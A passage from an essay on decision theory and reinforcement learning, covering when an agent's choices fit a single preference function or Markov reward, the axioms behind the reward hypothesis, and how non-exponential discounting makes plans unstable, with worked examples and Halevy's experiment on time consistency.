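The residents disagree only about moves between A and C. B scores 2 from A and C scores 3 from B, so the condition requires C to score 5 from A. For the resident who fails the condition, C scores −1 from A, and her scores around the circle add up to 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 instead of 0. Both residents are perfectly consistent by Lin's definition.

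The condition is stronger than necessary to prevent circles. Suppose the first resident dislikes moving house, so we subtract 1 from the score of every move. Moving from A to C now scores 4, but moving from A to B and then from B to C scores 1 + 2 = 3, so she fails the condition. She still can't go round in a circle, because she moves only when her utility rises by more than 1. The additive condition therefore excludes this kind of attachment to the status quo, which is common and seems harmless.

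Under the additive condition, the anchor no longer affects the agent's choices. From any belief state b, every option's score has the same u(b) subtracted from it, so the ranking doesn't change. The agent chooses as if it were simply picking the action with the highest expected utility for the next belief state.

### Restrictions that would give the definition more force

In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, Apesteguia and Ballester build a theory of reference-dependent choices by gradually adding structure. Each addition rules out certain inconsistencies in the decision-maker's choices, and they hold that the right amount of structure depends on the phenomenon being modeled. One could add structure to Lin's definition in the same way, but each addition would exclude some people who seem to have a perfectly good style.

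The most important change would be to fix what a belief state may contain before looking at what the agent does. If it contains only the player's cards, chips and chances of winning, no single function strictly favours what the erratic player does in all five hands. Someone has to choose the contents, though, and may leave out something that the agent reasonably cares about. Grace mentions a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come back. If her belief state contains only where she is, she seems to be going in a circle. It also needs to include whether she has seen Paris, because she wanted to see it for a bit and then go home. Fixing the contents also limits the freedom that Lin gives agents to interpret the world in their own way. To measure styles, though, Lin does something similar by sorting game situations into a limited set of discrete states and comparing what players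 do in each.

We could also require the ranking of options to be the same from every belief state. This would exclude the shopper with her fruit and the woman who moves back and forth between A and B, but also much ordinary behaviour. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch that Munro and Sugden describe, one randomly chosen group received coffee mugs and another received chocolate bars. When offered a swap a few minutes later, people showed a marked tendency to keep what they had. Other researchers found a similar attachment to the status quo in Harvard employees' choices of medical and pension plans. If we only want to rule out cycles, we can assume that there are none, as Munro and Sugden do, or adopt Sagi's condition. Either approach excludes less of this ordinary behaviour.

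Requiring the same ranking everywhere doesn't rule out any policy unless we also limit what belief states can contain. If they can contain the whole history, each history has only one possible predecessor, so we can assign a utility of 1 to every history whose last step followed the policy and 0 to the rest. This utility function has no anchor and can be built for any policy.

A third possibility is to require a simple preference function. The kind that can fit any policy is just a list of what the agent does. Over 100 hands against medium bets, the erratic player might need a list with 100 entries, whereas the cautious player needs only one number, the value she puts on folding, to cover every hand she plays. I find this the most natural explanation of what is wrong with the erratic player, since his "preferences" are no shorter than a record of his behaviour. But simplicity comes in degrees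 and depends on the language we use. "Raise on even-numbered hands" is a short rule only if we have a word for even numbers. People with many concerns would also count as less consistent than people with few, even if they applied all of them faithfully.

Finally, we could require the same function to work in several environments. A list of past actions doesn't help us predict choices in new situations, but knowing someone's preferences does. If the cautious player joins a new game with the same prizes but different odds, we can expect her to risk her 100 chips only when her chance of winning 160 is above 0.7. However, this requirement would exclude people whose preferences depend on what else is on offer, even if their style is very clear, such as a diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine. From a list with bottles at $10 and $20, she orders the $20 bottle, but when the restaurant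 adds one at $5, she switches to the $10 bottle. No single function can rank the $20 bottle strictly above the $10 bottle in one case and below it in the other, unless her belief state includes the wine list.

It can also be unclear what counts as the same preference in two very different settings. A woman who is cautious at cards may be reckless on a motorbike, and chips and injuries have no common scale. As with the game-playing agent that fights in 17 styles, we could say she has two preference functions or one that takes the activity as an input. If we say she has one, we need a reason to allow the activity as an input but not the hand's number in the sequence.

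## When preferences in each state add up to a single reward

Lin's rule looks only one step ahead, but it can still cover agents who accept something worse now to get something better later, such as people who save, study or train. It does so when the score of the next belief state includes everything that state makes possible.

### A one-step score that includes the future

Suppose that each move from b to b′ brings the agent a reward r(b, b′). The agent multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. Let V(b) be the largest discounted total it can collect starting from b. Then:

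V(b) = max [r(b, b′) + γV(b′)], taken over every b′ the agent can move to

This is the Bellman equation. It gives us an anchored preference function:

PF(b′, b) = r(b, b′) + γV(b′)

An agent that takes the highest-scoring step in every state also gets the best long-run total. Its first step earns r(b, b′) and takes it to b′, where the best possible total is V(b′). It then takes the best step from b′ and from each state after that. After n steps, the rewards still to come are multiplied by γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the total collected so far approaches V(b). If actions have uncertain results, the agent averages the scores, as in the expected-value version of Lin's rule.

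Suppose a woman lives in town A, where a year's work is worth 2 to her. Work in town C is worth 5 a year, but she must first train in town B for a year that is worth 0. After the training she can go on to C, where she would stay, or return to A. Her discount factor is 0.9.

Staying in C forever is worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.9² × 5 + … = 50, so V(B) is 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 50. Moving from A to B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45, compared with 20 for staying in A forever, so V(A) is 45. The table compares V with a greedy function that counts only the next reward.

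| Lives in | Option | Greedy score | Score including the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay in A | **2** | 2 + 0.9 × 45 = 42.5 |
| A | Move to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 50 = **45** |
| B | Return to A | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 45 = 42.5 |
| B | Move to C | **5** | 5 + 0.9 × 50 = **50** |

She never leaves A with the greedy function, but with the other she moves to B and then to C. She is consistent state by state under both functions, so she meets the definition with or without foresight. Her choice also depends on her patience, measured by the discount factor γ. Training is worth 5γ/(1 − γ) and staying in A is worth 2/(1 − γ), so she trains only if γ is above 0.4. Two people with the same rewards but different discount factors can therefore have different styles.

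Few agents can calculate V exactly. Lin notes that search and game-playing programs usually rely on an evaluation function, which estimates how promising an intermediate position is. In chess, programmers could write a fairly accurate one by hand, using features such as the value of the remaining pieces. Nobody managed this for Go, and programs improved only when they began to estimate a position's value from many simulated games. Two players' styles may therefore differ because of how they estimate the future as well as what they ultimately want.

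### From rankings of histories to rewards

The Bellman form derives preferences from rewards. We can also try to derive rewards from preferences. Suppose an agent ranks both complete histories, from start to finish, and gambles over those histories. A Markov reward gives each step a number that doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Is there a Markov reward that reproduces the agent's ranking?

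The question matters in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the "reward hypothesis" that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions that preferences must meet for this to be true.

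They begin with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In the table, A, B and C are gambles over histories, and p is a probability. "A ≿ B" means A is at least as good as B, and "A ~ B" means they are equally good.

| Axiom | In symbols | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | Someone can't rank a life in music against a life in law, and isn't indifferent between them |
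| Transitivity: rankings carry over | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse gamble is exactly as good as one in between | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p | Someone won't accept any risk of injury, however small, for any amount of money |
| Independence: mixing both options with the same third gamble doesn't change their ranking | A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for p between 0 and 1 | The man with the spare ticket is indifferent between Ann and Ben but would rather toss a coin |

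If an agent meets all four conditions, we can give every history h a utility u(h) such that the agent prefers gambles with higher expected utility. As Bowling and colleagues point out, we can then easily define the reward for each step t that follows history h as u(h followed by t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each may depend on everything before it, so this reward isn't Markov. To get a Markov reward, we need a further condition on how the past can affect the agent's preferences about the future.

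Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, propose memorylessness. Let τ be any past that ends in the current state, and let L and M be gambles over what happens next. Writing τ·L for "τ, then L", the condition is:

τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M

In words, the agent can ignore how it reached the current state when it compares possible futures. A diner might want meat for dinner if she had fish for lunch, and fish if she had meat. Her preferences break this condition when the state at dinner time doesn't include what she had for lunch.

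Memorylessness has a strong consequence. Putting the same step t in front of every gamble doesn't change the ranking. Two expected-utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. So for any later history τ, there is a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that:

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

We need only two numbers for each step, rather than a separate number for every history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also prove that, as long as every policy has a well-defined value, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

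To get a plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, they need a stronger axiom, which they call additivity. For any pasts τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, and any other gambles N and K:

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K if and only if p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K

Additivity roughly means that the past can't change how much the difference between two futures matters. Preferences can be memoryless without being additive. Suppose a headache halves a woman's enjoyment of the rest of her evening. She values an opera at 10 and a film at 6, so she prefers the opera with or without a headache, as memorylessness requires. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she goes out or receives a gift that a headache wouldn't spoil. Before the toss, she can swap the opera for the film, which would make the gift worth 3 more. Without a headache she keeps the opera, because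 it is worth 4 more than the film. With a headache it is worth only 2 more, so she chooses the film and the better gift.

An even stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, applies to agents who care only about where they start and finish, so any two routes between the same states are equally good. It doesn't hold for a figure skater, whose routine matters more than where on the ice it ends. Under this axiom, utility is the difference between the values of the start and end states, the same form we obtained from the additive condition on Lin's function.

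Bowling and colleagues add a single axiom to the original four, Temporal γ-Indifference. For every step t there is a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B, and writing γ for γ(t):

[1/(1 + γ)](t·A) + [γ/(1 + γ)]B ~ [1/(1 + γ)](t·B) + [γ/(1 + γ)]A

This is easier to read in terms of utilities:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

So going through t first reduces the difference between two futures by a fixed factor, or leaves it unchanged. The five axioms hold if and only if there is a Markov reward r(t), with a discount γ(t) for each step, whose expected discounted sum reproduces the agent's ranking. The diner breaks the new axiom because her ranking of fish and meat depends on lunch. A person also breaks it if having a child doubles the importance of everything afterwards for her, since her factor for that step would be 2, though her preferences can still be memoryless.

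The rewards are unique except for their scale, so doubling them all leaves the preferences unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. On this view, when we find that someone's preferences fit a single reward, we learn how those preferences are structured, but she needn't have any such number in her head.

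### Why independence gives Sequential Consistency

In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues discuss a condition called Sequential Consistency. Take a gamble C that might lead to history h. Write C[h → A] for the gamble we get by replacing everything that could follow h with A. The condition is:

h·A ≻ h·B if and only if C[h → A] ≻ C[h → B]

Here "≻" means "is strictly better than". What is best after h should be the same whether h has happened or is only one of several possibilities.

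This follows from independence, so the theorem doesn't need to assume it separately. Suppose C leads to h with probability p, and let D be what happens otherwise. Then C[h → A] is p(h·A) + (1 − p)D, and C[h → B] is p(h·B) + (1 − p)D. The two gambles differ only in what follows h, so by independence the agent must rank them the same way as h·A and h·B.

Agents who maximise one thing subject to a limit on the average of another can violate this condition. Suppose a traveller wants the most enjoyable trip with an expected cost of at most $100. Her train has a 50% chance of being cancelled, in which case she will spend $40 at home. If it runs, she can stay in a hotel, for a total of $150, or in a less pleasant hostel, for $80. Before she knows whether the train will run, planning to stay in the hotel has an expected cost of $95, so she prefers the hotel. Once she knows it will run, the hotel's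 expected cost is $150, which is over her limit, so she prefers the hostel. She applies the same rule both times, but no Markov reward represents it.

Bowling and colleagues think Sequential Consistency is much harder to reject than independence. But the traveller's rule isn't obviously foolish, and many organisations budget this way.

### Discounts that vary from step to step

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar result earlier by a different route. Pitis considers preferences over prospects, each of which combines a starting state s with a policy, and assumes that these preferences don't depend on the time or the earlier history. Four of the seven axioms are a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The other three concern choices over time:

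- **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.** If policies Π and Ω produce exactly the same events from s, then (s, Π) ~ (s, Ω). Someone breaks this if she cares what a policy would do in a room she can never enter.
- **Dynamic consistency.** Let T(s, a) be the gamble over next states after action a. Then (s, a then Π) ≻ (s, a then Ω) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω). The man who keeps putting off his work breaks this.
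- **Horizon continuity.** As n grows, the utility of following Π for n steps and then Ω approaches the utility of following Π forever. Someone breaks this if she assigns 1 to never lying and 0 to telling even one lie, however late.

Pitis uses these axioms to derive a version of the Bellman equation in which the discount can vary with the state and action. The discount can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less.

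An example shows why one fixed discount isn't always enough. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. It values the high path at 50, the middle path at 0 and the low path at 100, and it can jump down a level but can't climb back up. If we fix γ at 0.9 and fit the rewards to the optimal policy, the high path comes out at −30 and the middle path at −20, which reverses their order. No other fixed discount fits. With a fixed discount, the reward for staying on a path for one more step also determines the value of staying there forever, and the agent's preferences don't have to follow that pattern.

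However, Pitis proves that for any fixed discount below 1, there is a reward that gives the right optimal policy and the right value for it. The mistakes affect only the comparison of worse policies, so someone who only watches the agent follow its optimal policy would never notice them.

### Two aims with different discounts

One person's aims may also have different discounts. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two totals:

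| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | **3.20** |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. If the agent repeats the calculation each day, it gets the same answer, so it plays every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Its preferences are the same every day and each aim has its own Markov reward, but no single Markov reward represents the combination.

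Pitis proves a general version of this. The proof assumes the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, dynamic consistency, and Pareto indifference, which means that if two options are equally good for each of the agent's aims, the agent is indifferent between them overall. An agent violates Pareto indifference if two schedules are equally good for its work aim and equally good for its play aim, but it prefers one of them anyway. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Pareto indifference makes the overall value a weighted sum of the values for each aim. For this sum to have a single discount at each step, that discount has to equal the discount of every aim with nonzero weight, which is impossible if two of those aims have different discounts.

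The agent can stay consistent if the weights depend on the past. After one day, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.5 and the weight on work from 1 to 0.9. Always working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68. The agent therefore starts work as planned, but it has to remember the current weights.

The drawback of this solution is that the first day's preferences control every later day, so Pitis suggests letting the influence of past preferences fade. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. With slow fading, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, close to the maximum of 3.2.

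### Why a taste for uniformity does not fit

Suppose a woman walks to work and back every day. There is a fork on the way out and another on the way home, and both branches of each fork lead to the same place. She doesn't care whether she turns left or right, as long as she always turns the same way. If the state records only which fork she is at, no Markov reward represents this preference.

In a discounted problem, an action is optimal in a state when it gives the highest value of r + γV, as in the example of the three towns. This test applies to each state separately. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, then left and right must both pass the test at each fork. Any policy that mixes them, such as left on the way out and right on the way home, therefore takes an optimal action every time and is as good as the two uniform policies.

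She can't get what she wants by making the uniform policies nearly optimal, either. Let x_L and x_R be the rewards for turning left and right on the way out, and y_L and y_R the rewards on the way home. The discounted values of one round trip are:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Left, left | x_L + γy_L |
| Right, right | x_R + γy_R |
| Left, right | x_L + γy_R |
| Right, left | x_R + γy_L |

The first two values have the same sum as the last two, so the uniform policies can't both be better than both mixtures.

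Lin's anchored function has the same limitation on these states. It can fit the choices of a woman who always turns left by scoring left higher at both forks, but it can't represent a strict preference for uniformity. The two preferences would lead to different choices if roadworks forced a right turn on the way out. A woman who likes turning left would turn left on the way home, while one who likes uniformity would turn right.

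Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give a two-state example of the opposite preference, where the agent should choose a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. They consider three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

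Markov rewards can still describe some behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if a task is just to follow one particular policy, we can give a reward of +1 for each action that follows it and −1 for any other. The problem arises when we want to accept several policies but not their mixtures.

Abel and colleagues also found that such tasks are common in small environments. For each setting, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

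They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. A test of style that requires a single Markov reward across several environments might therefore fail an agent that pursues the same task in all of them.

### Adding memory to the state

A Markov reward can represent the preferences of the woman with the two forks if the state also records her last turn. She gets a reward of 1 for turning the same way as last time and 0 for changing. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating her last turn forever gives a total discounted reward of 10, while changing once and then repeating gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. On her first walk there is no last turn, so she can go either way. "Always left" and "always right" are now both optimal, and changing direction always lowers her total discounted reward.

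*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives a more practical example, in which a robot should get a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. The robot's state therefore has to include unfilled requests. Researchers often use a "reward machine" for such tasks. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes this as a device with a finite number of internal states that summarise the part of the history relevant to the reward.

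Keeping this memory small helps. Pitis estimates that with two states and two actions, the number of possible histories after n steps grows roughly like 4ⁿ, which is about a million after ten steps. The woman needs to remember only one turn, and the agent that combines work and play needs one number for each aim.

Some violations of the axioms remain however much an agent remembers. Someone who won't give up any safety for any amount of money, for example, violates continuity. Her preferences are lexicographic, meaning she compares options on safety first and considers money only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for decision problems of this kind.

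Adding memory also makes Lin's definition easier to satisfy, since a state that contains the whole past can fit any behaviour, so we need a way to decide how much memory to allow. For problems with a fixed number of periods, Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives this from the agent's preferences. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same physical situation, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and the agent remains indifferent after any further step they share. Under Haskell's axioms, which include dynamic consistency, this gives the smallest memory that still lets the agent evaluate plans one step at a time. Under further conditions, this memory separates into a part that affects beliefs and a part that affects tastes.

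This would give us a principled reason to include the woman's last turn but leave out the number of the card player's hand, unless he cares about that number. However, we would need to know how the agent ranks every plan after every history, including histories that never happen, and we can't learn all of that from its actual choices.

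## Stable preferences that reverse their own plans over time

The woman who moved to town B to train went on to town C as planned, because she discounted every year of waiting by the same factor. The man who puts off his work doesn't discount delays by a constant factor, and he drops his plan every morning.

### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans stable

Strotz noticed that people can give weight to a future pleasure because of its calendar date or its distance from the present. Someone might care more about champagne next September 26 because that day is her birthday, which remains true as the day approaches, while the distance to it shrinks.

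Strotz considered a consumer who adds up the utility of consumption at each date, weighted by a factor that depends only on how far away the date is. She can reconsider her plan at any time. Strotz proved that she is certain to keep it only if each extra unit of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, a pattern called exponential (or geometric) discounting.

The proof is short if we count time in days. Let w(n) be the weight on a reward *n* days away, with w(0) = 1, and suppose she can have x in *n* days or a larger reward y in *n* + 1 days. Today she prefers to wait for y if:

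w(n + 1)/w(n) > x/y

Tomorrow both rewards will be a day closer, so she will prefer to wait if:

w(n)/w(n − 1) > x/y

If the two ratios on the left differ, we can choose x and y so that x/y falls between them, and she will change her mind overnight. To avoid every such reversal, she needs the same ratio for every *n*. If we call it δ, then w(1) = δ, w(2) = δ² and w(n) = δⁿ. Each passing day then divides every weight by δ, which leaves all her rankings unchanged.

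In Strotz's illustration, a person's plans stay consistent only if she gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1956 as she will in 1957. Valuing champagne more on her birthday doesn't make her inconsistent, because the birthday affects how much she enjoys the champagne, not how she discounts the delay. Strotz called exponential discounting "the harmony case" and thought anyone who considered it realistic needed to explain why people would discount in this special way.

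### A present-biased agent

Economists often model impatience with two numbers, β and δ. An immediate reward of *x* is worth *x*, and the same reward after *n* days is worth βδⁿ*x*. The factor δ applies to each day of waiting, while β applies once to any reward that isn't immediate. If β is below 1, the agent is present-biased.

Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 0.99, and the agent can have 100 on day 30 or 120 on day 31.

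| Judging on | 100 on day 30 | 120 on day 31 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.7 × 0.99³⁰ × 100 = 51.8 | 0.7 × 0.99³¹ × 120 = **61.5** | 120 |
| Day 29 | 0.7 × 0.99 × 100 = 69.3 | 0.7 × 0.99² × 120 = **82.3** | 120 |
| Day 30 | **100** | 0.7 × 0.99 × 120 = 83.2 | 100 |

Up to day 29, the agent intends to wait, but it then takes the 100 as soon as it can, even though its rule never changed. If we count the delays as part of its situation, the agent is consistent state by state, as Lin requires, but not dynamically consistent.

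Hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *n* periods away has a weight of 1/(1 + κn), can also reverse an agent's plans. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) mentions a finding that many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. With weekly periods and κ = 1, $50 in three weeks is worth 50/4 = 12.50, less than $20 now. If both rewards are delayed by three years (156 weeks), the $20 is worth 20/157 = 0.13 and the $50 is worth 50/160 = 0.31.

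A reversal can also waste money. In an example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), an agent values going home at 0, and buying a gym membership and then exercising at 1. Once it has bought the membership, it values exercising at −1, so it goes home. We get these values if buying is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later enjoyment 30, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3:

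- Before buying: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1
- After buying: −16 + 30/2 = −1

Whether the agent buys the membership depends on whether it foresees that it will change its mind, which is the difference between sophisticated and naive choice. Lin's rule allows both, because an agent's forecast of what follows an action can include correct or incorrect predictions of its own later behaviour.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

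The people who preferred $20 now but $50 in the distant future compared both pairs of rewards from the same point in time, so they hadn't necessarily changed their minds. Halevy points out that such answers aren't inconsistent in themselves, although researchers have often taken them as a sign that people will abandon their plans.

Halevy separates three properties that are easy to confuse. Let I(s, t) mean that on day *s*, someone is indifferent between x on day *t* and y on day *t* + *d*. Each condition in the table must hold for all amounts, gaps *d* and shifts *k*. The symbol "⇔" means "if and only if".

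| Property | Condition | What can change without affecting her ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | I(s, t) ⇔ I(s, t + k) | Both rewards move later by the same amount, and she judges on the same day |
| Time invariance | I(s, t) ⇔ I(s + k, t + k) | Both rewards and the day on which she judges move together |
| Time consistency | I(s, t) ⇔ I(s + k, t) | She judges the same dated rewards on a later day |

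Any two of these properties imply the third:

- With stationarity and time invariance, I(s, t) ⇔ I(s + k, t + k) ⇔ I(s + k, t), which is time consistency.
- With time invariance and time consistency, I(s, t) ⇔ I(s + k, t + k) ⇔ I(s, t + k), which is stationarity.
- With stationarity and time consistency, I(s, t) ⇔ I(s, t + k) ⇔ I(s + k, t + k), which is time invariance.

We can see the same thing by asking an agent three questions about the smallest amount it would accept for waiting one more day instead of taking 100:

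| Agent | Asked today, 100 today | Asked today, 100 on day 30 | Asked on day 30, 100 that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.99) | 101.01 | 101.01 | 101.01 |
| Present-biased (β = 0.7, δ = 0.99) | 144.30 | 101.01 | 144.30 |

Stationarity requires the first two answers to match, time consistency the last two, and time invariance the first and last. An agent with any two of these properties also has the third. The present-biased agent has only time invariance, and it reverses its plan whenever the later reward is between 101.01 and 144.30.

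Strotz's result relies on time invariance because it assumes that the weights depend only on delay. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. In his example, someone's preferences about drinking wine violate stationarity, yet she and her future self agree about whether she should have wine on day 10. Halevy's result implies that such preferences can't be time invariant.

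### What Halevy's students did

Halevy put the three questions to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. In the first session, they chose between $100 at once and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and the same range of amounts in five. Four weeks later, they chose again between $100 at once and the same range a week later. A coin toss decided whether each student's earlier or later choices about weeks four and five would count. Halevy paid a few students in each class according to these choices, and the rest according to similar choices with a tenth of the money.

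| Properties that the $100 choices satisfied | Students (out of 117) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 35% |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 13% |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 21% |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 10% |
| None | 24 | 21% |

In the first experiment, 48% of participants were time consistent, or 60% if we ignore differences of a dollar. In a second experiment with 59 students, the figures were 42% and 56%.

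The textbook present-biased agent belongs with the 12 students who satisfied time invariance only, and just three of them leaned towards the present. In the second experiment, five of the six students in this group did. Present bias with an unchanging rule is a clear example of one kind of consistency without the other, but it explains little of the inconsistency that Halevy found.

The 25 students who satisfied only stationarity would have looked consistent in a single session. Halevy suggests that some students' answers changed because they were short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on at least one of the lists where $100 was available immediately, and only four of them gave time-invariant answers.

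This explanation also makes it unclear how many students really dropped a plan. Suppose a student plans to wait for the larger payment unless she is broke that week. If she is broke, she follows her plan by taking the smaller, earlier payment. Halevy's test counts her as time inconsistent because it compares her answers without recording how much cash she has. If her cash is part of her state, she could have applied the same preference function throughout.

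Some of the 15 students who satisfied only time consistency may have been thinking about risk. A student who doubts that the experimenter will pay her might demand a lot to give up money she could take now. If she is choosing between payment in week four and payment in week five, she might be willing to wait the extra week, assuming the money will be available in week four at all. If it is available then, she has no reason to change her answer.

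The sums were small and the delays short, so people may behave differently in other cases. Halevy discusses an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which people were time consistent about money but not about effort. Halevy thinks the design may explain the difference, partly because people made their first decisions about effort in the laboratory and their later ones online.

### A fixed final date and a moving horizon

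An agent can also carry out all its plans while treating similar situations differently. Suppose a gardener rents a plot for 30 days. She cares equally about everything she earns by day 30 and not at all about anything later. Each morning she gets a seed, which she can sell for 1 or plant to earn 3 five days later. She plants on days 1 to 25 and sells on days 26 to 30.

She would have described exactly this plan on day 1, and she never wants to depart from it, so she is dynamically consistent. But the seed, the price and the garden are the same on day 26 as on day 25. If her state contains only these things, she lacks state-by-state consistency, because no single preference function can rank planting strictly above selling on one day and below it on the next.

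Lattimore and Hutter call this kind of discounting a fixed lifetime. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) give their agents one in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* because it keeps plans stable.

An agent whose horizon moves forward with it can put off a reward forever. Suppose an agent always cares equally about today and tomorrow, and not at all about later days. It can collect a prize once. The prize is worth 1 on day 1 and grows by 1 each day. On day 10, the agent can have 10 now or 11 tomorrow, so it waits, planning to collect on day 11. On day 11, it can have 11 now or 12 tomorrow, so it waits again. It follows the same rule every day and never collects anything.

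Other agents do better with the same prize. One that shares the gardener's final date waits until day 30 and collects 30. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.93 collects on day 14. On day 13, waiting is worth 14 × 0.93 = 13.02, slightly more than the 13 on offer, but on day 14 it is worth only 15 × 0.93 = 13.95. (An agent that cared equally about all future days would have no best plan, because it could always do better by waiting one more day.)

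Lattimore and Hutter use a similar example, with prizes of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and describe the endless delay as the worst behaviour that time-inconsistent discounting can cause. They note that many game-playing programs have a moving horizon because they search a fixed number of moves ahead. This seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way.

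### The general condition for stable plans

Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use a different schedule of weights on each day of its life. Let d(k, t) be the weight that it gives on day *k* to a reward on day *t*. They prove that the agent's plans are stable in every environment if and only if, for each day *k*, there is a positive number α(k) such that:

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t), for every day *t* from *k* onwards

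Each day's schedule must equal the first day's schedule for the remaining days, multiplied by a positive constant. This is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by that constant doesn't change which plan is best.

Proportional schedules are necessary for consistency because, without them, the relative weight of some two dates changes over time, and we can build a choice that the agent will reverse, as in the proof of Strotz's result. For the present-biased agent, the weight of day 31 divided by the weight of day 30 is 0.99 on day 1 but 0.693 on day 30. The agent prefers 120 on day 31 to 100 on day 30 only when this ratio is above 100/120, or about 0.833, so on day 1 it plans to wait for the 120, but on day 30 it takes the 100.

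| Schedule | Weight on day *k* of a reward on day *t* | What matters | Stable plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^(t − k) | Delay | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | Delay | No |
| Moving horizon | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | Delay | No |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0 | Date | Yes |
| Power | 1/t² | Date | Yes |

If the weights depend only on the date, the condition always holds, with every α(k) equal to 1. If they depend only on the delay, it holds only for exponential discounting, which is Strotz's result. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results on learning agents to date-based weights, if those weights shrink faster than exponential ones.

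Under power discounting, an agent becomes more patient as it gets older. Suppose we offer it a reward of 100 now or 120 the next day. On day 5, it gives the next day's reward (5/6)² = 0.69 times the weight of an immediate one, so it takes the 100. On day 30, it gives the next day's reward (30/31)² = 0.94 times the weight, so it waits for the 120. It would have agreed with both choices on day 1. Lattimore and Hutter observe that children plan a few months or at most years ahead, while adults also think about retirement. The theorem shows that someone can grow more patient in this way without abandoning a plan.

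Small departures from the condition do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter define the loss as the difference in value, under the agent's first-day weights, between its best plan and what it ends up doing. If rewards are between 0 and 1, this loss is at most the sum of the day-to-day changes in the weights, plus an allowance for rewards so distant that they hardly matter.

For example, if a program discounts by a factor of 0.9 and ignores everything more than 50 steps ahead, their formula shows that it loses at most about 0.05 out of a possible total of about 9. The agent with the growing prize doesn't discount, so each morning a new day enters its horizon at full weight, and the changes never become small.

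### Whether the date belongs in the state

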